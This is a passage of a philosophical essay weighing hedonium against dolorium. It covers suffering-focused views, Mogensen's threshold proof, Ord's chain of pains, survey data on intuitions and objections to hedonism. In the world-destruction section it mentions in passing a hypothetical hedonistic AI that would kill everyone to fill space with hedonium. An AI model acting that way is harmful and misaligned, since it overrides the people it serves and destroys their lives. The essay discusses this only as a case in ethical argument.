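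Heathwood's theory, by contrast, makes equality look likely, and Moen's is compatible with almost any answer. None of the three specifies how much computation a unit of feeling requires, which we would need to know to put a number on H or D.

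## The view that extreme suffering outweighs any amount of bliss

Suppose a civilisation turns the Virgo Supercluster into hedonium, except for one planet, which it turns into dolorium. Bostrom estimates that the supercluster has 10¹³ stars, so at one planet per star there would be about ten trillion planets of hedonium. If H equals D and a unit of pain matters as much as a unit of pleasure, the dolorium cancels out one planet of hedonium and barely changes the total.

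Some people think this future would be worse than an empty supercluster, because nothing on the other planets makes up for what happens on that one. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that pleasure can't outweigh pain, least of all when the pleasure is one person's and the pain is another's. David Pearce writes that no amount of happiness in some organisms can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes both passages in his 2013 essay against the view, *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, and adds that Popper meant his remark as a rule of thumb for public policy, not as a complete moral theory.

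### How much more suffering could count

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Ord separates four positions:

- Pleasure counts, but pain counts more. The exchange rate is the number of units of pleasure that someone requires to make up for one unit of pain, e.g. ten.
- Pleasure counts, but past some threshold no amount of it makes up for the suffering. Someone might accept a headache after a good party and still think that no number of parties makes up for an hour of burning alive.
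- Pleasure counts only as a tie-breaker, so no amount of it makes up for even a pinprick. Philosophers call this kind of priority lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match.
- Only suffering counts.

People can reach the last position from the view that pleasure only removes a lack. In *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, Ajantaival (2021) calls views "minimalist" if they hold that one outcome is better than another only because it contains less of something bad. Knutsson (2019) defends a version of this view in *The world destruction argument*, drawing on ideas from Lukas Gloor and Brian Tomasik. When he examines his own experiences, including major accomplishments, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing he would call better than neutral. He grants that people who report positive feelings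 may not be mistaken, since they may be labelling similar experiences differently, and he isn't sure what more anyone can say to settle the question.

The positions give these verdicts on the supercluster, assuming that H equals D:

| Position | Hedonium everywhere, compared with an empty supercluster | Hedonium with one planet of dolorium, compared with an empty supercluster |
|---|---|---|
| Finite exchange rate | Better | Better, unless the rate is above about ten trillion |
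| Threshold | Better | Worse, if the suffering on the planet crosses the threshold |
| Full lexical priority | Better | Worse, and a single pinprick would be enough |
| Only suffering counts, or pleasure only removes a lack | No better | Worse, by as much as if the planet existed alone |

An exchange rate makes little difference when there is ten trillion times as much hedonium as dolorium, but it can matter a lot when the amounts are closer. With an exchange rate of *r*, the earlier condition for a good future becomes

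(expected energy spent on hedonium) ÷ (expected energy spent on dolorium) > *r* × D ÷ H

If H equals D and hedonium gets twice as much energy as dolorium, as in the earlier example, the future is good overall if 1.5 units of bliss balance one unit of suffering, and bad overall if it takes 3.

Whether dolorium crosses the threshold depends on what it is made of. Dolorium made of headaches might never cross a threshold for the intensity of a single experience. If the threshold applies to whole lives, a mind that exists for one second of agony may not have had a terrible enough life to count. The view condemns every possible planet of dolorium only if a large enough total of suffering can cross the threshold, however mild or brief each part is.

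### What an exchange rate measures

Ord doubts that a finite exchange rate between suffering and happiness makes sense, because the two would need a common unit and he can think of only two candidates. If the unit is moral value, the extra weight on suffering disappears by definition. If the unit is a contribution to how well someone's life goes, the extra weight remains, but the view then implies that some trades are wrong even though they make a person's life better.

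Benthamite, who posts short videos about philosophy, replies by defining units that closely resemble hedonium and dolorium. One unit of happiness is the happiest brain that can be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the most miserable brain that can be built from the same number. Someone can then say without contradiction that it takes two of the happy brains to make up for one of the miserable ones. Shulman similarly suggests distinguishing traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by how they would trade hedonium against dolorium.

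These definitions avoid Ord's dilemma, but they don't distinguish between two kinds of disagreement. Knutsson points out that two people who disagree about how to trade hedonium against dolorium may disagree about how much pain matters, or only about how much pain the hardware produces.

### Bliss that belongs to somebody else

A patient who has a painful operation and then enjoys twenty healthy years gets both the pain and the reward, and can decide that the pain was worth it. The minds on the planet of dolorium get only pain, and bliss on another planet does nothing for them.

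This is probably the most intuitive argument for the view, but on its own it would also count against adding up suffering across minds. Pains in different minds are just as separate as a pain in one mind and a pleasure in another. Yet if a civilisation could rescue either one mind or a million minds from dolorium, almost everyone would rescue the million, although the one left behind gains nothing from it. People who add up suffering across minds therefore need a further reason to deny that happiness in one mind can offset suffering in another.

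They might say that suffering calls for help in a way that a lack of happiness does not. Popper thought that a person in pain makes a direct moral appeal, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. Ord notes that the person in pain is also worse off, so the example changes two things at once. He suggests a test that separates them, in which we can either spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would help the wretched person, or who finds the choice hard, may care about the worst-off more than about suffering as such. That view would still give priority to the minds in dolorium, but it doesn't imply that pleasure can't outweigh pain.

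Creating hedonium usually helps nobody who already exists, since an empty planet has no inhabitants who miss out on bliss. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes an essay by a former classical utilitarian who used to think the absence of sentient life was tragic but no longer does. Even then, the essayist found this view counterintuitive, while accepting that it followed from maximising happiness minus suffering. The philosopher Jan Narveson similarly said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

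If Narveson is right, hedonium is close to worthless, since nearly all of it would consist of minds that wouldn't otherwise exist. But his view leaves open whether pleasure can outweigh pain. Someone could agree with him and still think that, for a person who already exists, a million years of bliss would make up for an hour of agony. Ord makes the same point about the general argument, which he thinks is often about creating new lives rather than suffering and happiness.

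People also appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Most citizens accept this, but a few leave. Many readers sympathise with those who leave, which may suggest that no amount of joy makes up for the child's suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks it is a better explanation that those who leave are probably refusing to take part in a wrong, since leaving does nothing for the child. He imagines instead that the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but saving her would destroy that happiness. In this case he no longer has the intuition that the joy fails to make up for her suffering, though the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld still had it when he considered a similar case.

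Similarly, a planet of dolorium that a civilisation builds as fuel for its hedonium may seem much worse than one that arises by accident, even though both cases contain the same amounts of pleasure and pain. Anyone testing their intuitions about the supercluster should probably imagine the accident, because otherwise they may be reacting to the builders' cruelty.

People who think pleasure and pain do cancel out must accept an awkward conclusion: it would be an improvement to replace a galaxy of ecstatic minds with a thousand planets of dolorium plus enough minds that each feel only slightly better than nothing. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and Ajantaival counts it in favour of minimalist views that they don't imply it. The case isn't far-fetched by the standards of this subject, since hedonium might turn out to be a huge number of mild pleasures.

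### A proof from two modest premises

Mogensen offers the most careful argument that some suffering is beyond compensation, though he doesn't endorse the conclusion. It starts from two premises that many people would accept:

- A large enough number of lives of unrelieved torture is worse than *any* number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are not worth living along with them makes things worse overall.

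He then shows that one tortured life is also worse than any number of barely bad lives. Suppose instead that some number of barely bad lives, say a million, were at least as bad as one tortured life. Then two million would be at least as bad as two tortured lives, and so on up to the number of tortured lives in the first premise, which would contradict that premise.

Let T be one tortured life, B a barely bad life, Y any number of blissful lives and X everyone who exists anyway. Reading ">" as "is better than", the rest of the proof goes:

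1. *n*B > T, for every number *n*.
2. X > X + Y + *n*B, for some number *n*.
3. X + Y + *n*B > X + Y + T, from adding X and Y to both sides of line 1.
4. So X > X + Y + T.

The conclusion is that adding both Y and T would make things worse than adding neither, however large and blissful Y is. Y could be all ten trillion planets of hedonium, and T could be a single mind.

The proof needs three assumptions about how "better than" works. One is that any two populations are comparable, so that either one is better or they are equally good. Mogensen finds it plausible to deny this, but denying it does little to avoid the conclusion. A weaker version of the result still holds, in which no amount of bliss can make up for some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion. The planet of dolorium would contain about half a million times that many, since Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ brains per star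 gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ brains for a planet that catches as much starlight as Earth does.

Another assumption is that the ranking of two populations doesn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Without it, as the philosopher Derek Parfit observed, research into ancient Egypt could be relevant to whether we should have children. The last assumption is that if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up this last assumption.

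The remaining option is to reject a premise. Someone could reject the one about adding good lives by holding that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad ones can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory of this kind that gives each life two numbers, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. In the simplest version, the second number matters only when the totals of the first are equal.

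This could let the best human lives outweigh extreme suffering, but it may not do the same for hedonium. A mind that is only reward circuitry, with no memory or language, has no obvious autonomy or meaning, so its deep number might be zero. If agony lowers the deep number while simple pleasure doesn't raise it, a single mind in dolorium would still outweigh the whole supercluster of hedonium. If agony doesn't affect the deep number either, the two substances can cancel out.

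The other premise is popular. Baker explains in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* that many philosophers like views on which enough terrible lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones, because otherwise enough mildly bad lives would be worse than billions of lives of torture. Ord's main argument against thresholds is a reason to accept that enough mildly bad lives would be worse.

### A chain of smaller pains

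Consider an hour of each of these pains, from worst to mildest:

burning alive → kidney stone → toothache → headache → sore throat → slightly stiff neck

Suppose that a thousand hours of each pain are at least as bad as one hour of the pain before it. Then 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, hours of a slightly stiff neck are at least as bad as one hour of burning alive. Now suppose that a happy year makes up for an hour of a stiff neck, which seems more than enough. If the amounts add up, 10¹⁵ happy years make up for an hour of burning alive. By Bostrom's estimate for ordinary biological people, the supercluster could provide that many happy years in about a third of a second.

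Someone who believes in a threshold might say that no number of hours of toothache is as bad as one hour of a kidney stone. Ord would then insert a hundred more pains between those two, each barely distinguishable from the next. If every pain is only finitely worse than its neighbour, a kidney stone is only finitely worse than a toothache. To keep the threshold, the believer must therefore accept that two neighbouring pains feel almost the same and yet one is infinitely worse than the other.

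Ord finds two other ways out, and neither is attractive. One is that at some point adding a single pinprick to a number of pinpricks makes things infinitely worse. The other is that there is some tiny amount of value that no amount of extra happiness can add up to.

A defender can reply that the threshold lies where pain becomes unbearable, and that this is a blurry region with no exact edge. The chain argument would then resemble the old puzzle about taking grains of sand from a heap one at a time. Nobody can say which grain makes the difference, but nobody concludes that heaps don't exist. Likewise, the chain argument might be faulty even if no one can point to the faulty step. This reply makes the threshold less strange, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Little depends on whether a pile counts as a heap, whereas here a few barely noticeable steps separate pain that an afternoon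 of happiness might make up for from pain that a universe of happiness couldn't.

One could also say that the total badness of mild pains, such as toothaches, approaches a ceiling as their number grows. A thousand hours of toothache could then be as bad as one hour of a kidney stone without two thousand hours being as bad as two hours of a kidney stone. But then, as in the problem of ancient Egypt, one more toothache matters less if there are already many elsewhere, including in galaxies that nobody can reach.

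The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* defends the opposite choice. Some minimalists think that enough mild suffering can be worse than extreme suffering, but the essay calls this arguably the least plausible kind of minimalist view. Both sides rely at some point on judgments about enormous numbers, which Ord gives a good reason to distrust, since a million and a billion sufferers feel much the same to us. The chain at least builds up to the enormous number in small steps that people can think about one at a time. This seems to favour Ord, though a single bad step would ruin his argument.

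### Trades that everyone wants

People often accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, such as when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre or stay hungry to see the end of a film. Ord imagines that everyone in a population wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to their own lives. If a unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, the trade makes things morally worse, even though everybody is better off and nobody else is affected. He considers this the strongest objection to every form of the view.

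It is a strong objection to a high exchange rate, and an even stronger one to full lexical priority. But Mogensen's version of the threshold applies to whole lives, so it lets people make any trade that improves their own life. A life with an hour of agony followed by a million years of bliss doesn't count as a tortured life if it is good overall. This fits the compensation argument well, since the person who suffers also gets the bliss.

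The objection arises again when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a million people each accept a one-in-a-million chance of a tortured life in return for a large and certain benefit. Each may be choosing sensibly, and people make similar trade-offs whenever they drive to a concert. But there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will end up with the tortured life, and on Mogensen's threshold, no benefit to the others could then make up for it. Mogensen mentions a related objection by Michael Huemer, who argues that lexical theories lead to absurd results under uncertainty. Several philosophers have proposed ways to avoid this problem, but anyone applying a threshold to the far future needs one of them, because almost every plan carries some risk of creating a tortured life.

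### Destroying the world

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart coined the name "negative utilitarianism" and objected that a negative utilitarian should want to destroy the world. If only suffering counts, painlessly killing everyone would be good because it would prevent all future human and animal suffering. Many philosophers regard this objection as decisive. Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem for his own theory three years earlier, in Swedish.

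The objection is stronger against some forms of the view than others. With a finite exchange rate, destroying the world is an improvement only if the future would be bad on balance at that rate. With a threshold, it is an improvement if anyone in the future will suffer enough to cross the threshold, which Mogensen thinks many people would treat as a virtual certainty. He offers two ways to soften this result. One is to set the threshold so high that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. This may work for ordinary human suffering but not for dolorium, if dolorium turns out to be intense pain. He also points out that the threshold is a claim about which outcomes are better, and people may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which outcomes are better.

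In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. Suppose someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that they should do it, even if Earth is already a paradise. Hedonium is the clearest example of such a replacement, and Bostrom's hedonistic AI would kill everyone for this reason. Knutsson therefore argues that a traditional utilitarian can't reject negative utilitarianism merely because it could imply that we should kill everyone.

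Defenders of traditional utilitarianism could say that killing everyone would hardly ever be the best option in practice. Knutsson replies that negative utilitarians can say the same. If humans alone died out, more wild animals might suffer, with nobody to help them. If all life on Earth died out, sentient creatures might evolve again, or a crueller civilisation might colonise the space that humans would have used. An AI that killed everyone might go on to create far more minds than it destroyed. Both kinds of utilitarian also have reasons to cooperate with people who don't share their goals. Knutsson doesn't claim to know which kind is more likely to face a situation where killing everyone is best, but he says nobody has shown that it is the negative utilitarian.

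He also argues that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. His examples are putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. These examples don't apply very well to destroying the world. The animal is better off dying and the attacker is the threat, but most of the people killed in destroying the world would want to live and wouldn't be threatening anyone.

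Knutsson's parallel seems to hold between the two kinds of utilitarian, but it doesn't answer someone who rejects both theories because they permit killing everyone. It also doesn't answer a version of the objection that involves no killing, as Knutsson recognises when he separates the wrongness of killing from the question of whether a theory gives suffering too much weight. Suppose nobody has to die, and the only choice is whether a new supercluster of hedonium with one planet of dolorium comes to exist. The threshold view still favours leaving the supercluster empty, and some people will find that unacceptable.

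### What people say when asked

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked people in the United States to make trades like these. In one study, 474 people considered a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some always extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest always extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. The participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for this world to exist than not. Others said what share of the time everyone would have to be happy, and their answers were almost identical.

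The next study, with 356 people, used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. The researchers varied whether each kind of experience was extreme or mild. In a third study, with 278 people, they used only mild experiences and told participants that the good and bad ones were exactly equally intense.

| Happiness and suffering in the imagined world | Average percentage who must be happy | Happy people for each unhappy person |
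|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love, like torture | 75.6 | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72.0 | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82.0 | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 61.9 | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 64.6 | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness and suffering of equal intensity | 61.8 | 1.6 |

On average, people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, but not nearly heavily enough to imply a threshold beyond which no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for torture should answer that 100 percent of people must be happy. Given the average and spread of the answers about love and torture, at most about a third of participants can have given that answer. In the study with equal intensities, the most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of people answered 50 or 51.

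The ratios in the table can't be treated as exchange rates, because people seem to have paid attention mostly to how many inhabitants were happy and adjusted a little for how strong the feelings were. If mild happiness is +1 and extreme suffering is −100, someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would want just over 99 percent of people to be happy, but the average answer was 82 percent. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, the same person would be satisfied if 1 percent were happy, but the average answer was 62 percent. This is a serious weakness here, because hedonium and dolorium differ from ordinary life mainly in how much feeling they contain.

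The answers also change a lot with the question. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and, in return, give either another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure or ten other people one minute each. All 14 refused to press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, the lowest answer was 800. When asked how many people would have to benefit, all but one said that no number was large enough. The sample is tiny, but the contrast makes sense if people react differently to causing pain than to judging a world that already contains it, as Mogensen suspects about Omelas.

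In a further study, Caviola and colleagues tested Narveson's slogan by asking 157 people to imagine a world of a million people who feel neither good nor bad. Participants rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding someone extremely happy scored 5.06, and adding someone extremely unhappy scored 3.08, which is about as far from the midpoint. So, on average, people saw a new happy life as an improvement rather than neutral, and gave it about as much weight as a new miserable life. However, a seven-point scale leaves little room to express the view that a life of torture is a thousand times as bad as a life of bliss is good.

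In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering nevertheless reads the results as support for prioritizing the prevention of futures with large numbers of miserable beings. An exchange rate of about 1.5 is weak support for this, because it would change the verdict on a future only if the amounts of happiness and suffering were already fairly close. It certainly wouldn't change the verdict on a future with one planet of dolorium and ten trillion of hedonium.

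All of these participants were also judging extremes they had never felt. If Shulman is right that this makes people underrate pleasure, their answers may be far too pessimistic about hedonium. Vinding's reply implies that their answers could just as easily be too optimistic about dolorium.

Neither point affects the compensation argument. If the planet of dolorium is unacceptable because its inhabitants get nothing in return, it doesn't matter how good hedonium feels, since those inhabitants would never feel it.

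## The view that hedonium is not the best possible future

Someone can believe that pleasure is good, that it has no upper limit and that enough of it makes up for suffering, and still not want a universe of hedonium. According to LessWrong, some people who expect a happiness-maximising AI to fill the universe with hedonium would welcome it. Others find the prospect so unappealing that they treat it as evidence that happiness isn't the only thing worth wanting. Their objection is mostly that hedonium would use up resources that could have gone to something much better, not that it would be bad.

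### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone inside it would float in a tank, falsely believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, and the New Statesman (2025) quotes his remark that plugging in is "a kind of suicide". Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* explains his conclusion that something besides experience matters to us. We want to be kind, for example, and not just to feel as if we were.

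Hedonium seems even more open to this objection than the machine. The person in the tank at least has the appearance of friends and achievements, which a mind consisting only of reward circuitry might lack.

Hedonists usually answer that people refuse for bad reasons. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains the refusal. Surveys give this some support, because people who imagine that they are already in the machine are more willing to stay than people outside are to enter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses other ways the example can mislead, such as by bringing in moral concerns. Someone might refuse because their children need them, which is not evidence about whether life in the machine would be good for the person living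 it.

A question about hedonium can easily avoid both problems. Suppose a civilisation can fill an empty galaxy either with people who have real friends and make real discoveries, or with minds that feel slightly more pleasure but only seem to have these things. Nobody would have to leave a life or abandon children. Attachment to the status quo therefore can't fully explain why someone would still prefer the real lives, though they may be favouring what is familiar.

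One good reason for refusing to make hedonium also doesn't apply in an empty galaxy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Phoebe, a physicist who is close to a prizewinning theory and has formally refused to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan drugs her and puts her in one because it will give her more pleasure. He leaves an unconscious android in her place, and her family never notice. Carlsmith's intuition is that this is wrong whether or not it makes Phoebe's life worse, because Allan overrode her decision about her own life. Making hedonium out of uninhabited planets doesn't override anyone's decision about their own life, so this intuition counts against converting people into hedonium but not against hedonium itself.

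In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them. He also sees no value in things that nobody experiences, such as beautiful pictures produced by a screensaver in a closed room. For full value, he wants both a real discovery and someone who enjoys it, and hedonium could supply only the joy.

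A hedonist can reply that people learn to value discovery because it usually brings pleasure, and that they keep valuing it out of habit even when they imagine cases where it brings none. Yudkowsky points out that pleasure can be one reason for an action without being the only one. Someone who takes ibuprofen while writing may want both to stop the headache and to finish the piece. This shows that people can value things other than pleasure for their own sake, but a hedonist can still say that they are mistaken.

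### Goods that hedonium leaves out

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, compares hedonism with the two other main theories of wellbeing. Objective-list theorists count goods besides pleasure, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Preference theorists think a life goes well when the person gets what they want.

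The three theories have similar practical implications today, since money, education and health help people on all of them. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between the theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine it filling the future with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, this future could lose almost everything of value. They also describe the opposite mistake. If only experience matters, a future of people living rich lives of striving, understanding and friendship would waste a vast amount of resources that could have run happiness machines.

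Preference theories provide a weaker objection to hedonium than they might seem to. Philosophers usually suppose that the experience machine refutes hedonism but not preference theories, since most people want real lives and the machine wouldn't give them one. Bramble (2016) questions this in *The Experience Machine*. Hedonium gives a further reason to question it, because a designer could choose what the minds want. If each mind wants only to feel exactly as it does, all of its preferences are satisfied. A preference theorist could still object on behalf of people alive now who want the universe to contain something else, but not on behalf of the minds in hedonium.

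So the main objection has to come from the objective list, and hedonists ask how anyone knows what belongs on it. Some claim to have better evidence that pleasure is good than anyone has for the other goods. They say that when they sink into a hot bath, they are directly aware that the pleasure is good, just as they are directly aware of how red looks to them, and that nobody is aware of the value of autonomy in this way.

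Carlsmith, who isn't a hedonist, thinks this argument fails. Someone who feels a pleasure learns what it is like, which is a fact about how the world is, but they need a further step to conclude that the pleasure ought to exist. If people have some faculty that lets them take this step, someone who thinks friendship or knowledge is good in itself can appeal to it too. This seems right, and it leaves hedonism without any special evidence that other theories of value lack.

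Carlsmith also thinks that critics are too quick to sneer at hedonium. They imagine a rat on a heroin drip, when the best possible pleasure might feel like "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love". The post *hedonium is ai alignment*, which argues that people should aim for hedonium, suggests devices that simulate an enlightened monk at the peak of bliss. These descriptions give anyone who objects that hedonium sounds squalid a reason to reconsider. They won't satisfy an objective-list theorist, who cares whether the minds have actually won anything or love anybody.

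People who find the hedonist's future attractive may also be picturing happy lives, which hedonium needn't contain. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* gives the example of a man about to propose. A civilisation could simulate his state of mind, show him his girlfriend saying yes, and run that moment in a loop. This would probably take far fewer resources than simulating the whole relationship each time.

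Simulating social contact also takes a lot of computing power. The essay compares it to an online game that slows down when too many players gather, because the system has to update each player about all the others. Simulating a hundred people who all know each other means tracking 4,950 relationships, which would be unnecessary for a hundred hermits. A computer might be able to run so many more hermits that they produced more pleasure in total, even if each was somewhat less happy. The pleasure that takes the least computing power might be something nonhuman, such as a butterfly's enjoyment of nectar from a marigold, repeated across the universe.

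One reply is that pleasure may require consciousness, and consciousness may require memory, plans and a sense of time, so hedonium would consist of lives. The essay answers that this reply relies too heavily on a claim that might be false. Anyone who would reject the butterflies even if they did feel pleasure already cares about something besides pleasure. A consistent hedonist can accept the butterflies, and the essay offers no argument against doing so except that it seems absurd. But a hedonist who accepts them can't recommend that future by describing happy people.

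### Whether one missing part spoils the rest

An objective list that includes pleasure doesn't by itself make hedonium worthless, since a universe of hedonium would still contain an astronomical amount of pleasure. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile*. He thinks that human values have many parts, and that for some of these parts, leaving out just that one could destroy nearly all the value of the future.

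Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except the desire not to repeat itself, which finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when there is no friend. In a third case, a machine makes real discoveries but has no feelings, and nobody enjoys what it finds. Yudkowsky expects futures like these to be dull. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* similarly describes a future without human values as perhaps only "a dull, boring loss", and mentions blobs of perpetual orgasm as one form such a future could take.

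Moorhouse and MacAskill give a simple model of how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose the value of a future is the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.01 on a fifth has an average score of 0.72, but its value is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.007

If there are five factors and every score is equally likely, the expected value of a future is about 0.03. Hedonium might score 1 for happiness and 0 for autonomy. Its value would then be zero, however much of it there was.

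A hedonist can ask why we should multiply the goods together. If autonomy is one of the factors, the model implies that a newborn's happiness is worth almost nothing, which is hard to believe. A pluralist, who thinks there are several basic goods, could avoid this by adding the goods instead. But then hedonium might still be the best future. Suppose an ordinary good life yields 1 unit of pleasure and 9 units of other goods per joule, while hedonium yields 1,000 units of pleasure and nothing else. Hedonium is then a hundred times better per joule, even though pleasure is only a tenth of the ordinary life's value.

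Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a more general version of this problem. If each parcel of resources contributes separately to the total, the best future consists of as many copies as possible of whichever arrangement produces the most value per unit of resources. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Pluralists who add up value this way therefore end up filling the universe with copies of one thing, even if it isn't hedonium. To avoid that, they have to say that variety matters and that another copy adds less value than the first.

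The minds in hedonium wouldn't be bored, which gives hedonists a good answer to Yudkowsky's worry about repetition. Yudkowsky himself thinks that the human need for novelty is a quirk of how we evolved, and that most possible minds would explore only until they found the best available option, then stick with it. Hedonists can therefore ask why this quirk should decide what to do with the universe. Yudkowsky replies that the values people regard as universal have the same evolutionary history. A hedonist who rejects the love of variety because it evolved has to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out the love of pleasure, and claiming to be directly aware of pleasure's goodness doesn't seem to be enough.

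### Whether identical moments count separately

Apart from concerns about boredom, many identical moments of bliss may not contain more bliss than one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. If Unification is true, a universe filled with copies of one perfect moment contains that moment only once, and all the hedonium after the first piece adds no bliss.

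Bostrom argues for Duplication. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of their resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. He finds this implausible, and even more so if the universe is infinite, as he thinks the evidence suggests. Every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly exist somewhere already, and nobody could ever cause any new pain or pleasure.

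Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will wrongly measure 3.1. We can trust our reading because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones. But if identical experiences merge, each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 occurs exactly once, so correct readings are no longer more common.

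The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification with a story about two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces until the two brains have changed places. Zuboff argues that you never moved across the table, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about who *you* are, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout.

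Bostrom's case looks stronger. Even if Unification is true, it would be a small problem for someone building hedonium, because only exact duplicates would merge. Forty yes-or-no differences in how a moment feels would be enough to make 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, distinct versions.

His account of when one mind becomes two has an odd consequence for H. He imagines a mind running on a computer made of copper wires, then inserts a thin insulating sheet along the middle of every wire and component. Each half still carries the same signals but can now work independently, so he concludes that there are two minds. In his idealised model the strength of the signals doesn't matter, and he turns up the power only later, when he moves the halves apart. A builder could therefore double the pleasure per joule, and likewise double D, just by splitting the wires, and could repeat this until they were too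 thin to work.

Bostrom even thinks that there can be a fraction of a mind. Suppose a computer's parts each give the right output only 99 percent of the time, but on one run they all get it right. He sees no level of unreliability at which the experience would suddenly disappear, so he suggests that its quantity shrinks gradually as the parts become less reliable, perhaps to 0.85 of a mind. If so, hedonium made from unreliable parts would produce less pleasure than it appeared to, even when every part worked correctly.

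Someone who values variety can agree that a trillion duplicate moments of bliss are all real, separate experiences and still think that the last one adds almost nothing. But they need to say what counts as variety. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that a level of Super Mario Brothers doesn't become new because the pixels are a slightly different colour, and the forty small differences would probably fail for the same reason. The hedonist can answer that each moment feels just as good to the mind that has it, whatever exists elsewhere. If variety affected a moment's value, then, as in Parfit's example of ancient Egypt, the value of creating a mind today could depend on whether a similar mind existed in a distant galaxy long ago.

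### Whether hedonium is pleased about anything

In a 2015 post, *Hedonium's semantic problem*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong doubts that a very simple program could be happy. His example is a program with a counter labelled "My_happiness", set to its maximum, that endlessly repeats the sentence "I have ultimate happiness!" The label can't be what makes the program happy, because if it were, English speakers could turn this hedonium into dolorium by swapping the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", without changing anything in the machine.

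Armstrong holds that a mind's symbols get their meaning from how they fit the world around it. A simulated Napoleon who fights a simulated Waterloo can predict what the troops will do and learn from his mistakes, so his thoughts are about something. If a brain matching Napoleon's formed by chance in empty space, there would be no battle for its thoughts to be about.

Armstrong thinks this makes hedonium much harder to build than it sounds. If its bliss involves remembering an earlier happy moment, the program has to store and retrieve real memories, because a piece of code called "memory" would be just another label. If its bliss involves expecting things to get better, it must be possible for that expectation to be wrong. But if a program runs identically a trillion times, its expectations come true either every time or never. Armstrong thinks a designer who added enough memory, choice and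 interaction to solve these problems would end up with a population of extremely happy agents. He probably wouldn't object to that, but he isn't sure it should still be called "hedonium".

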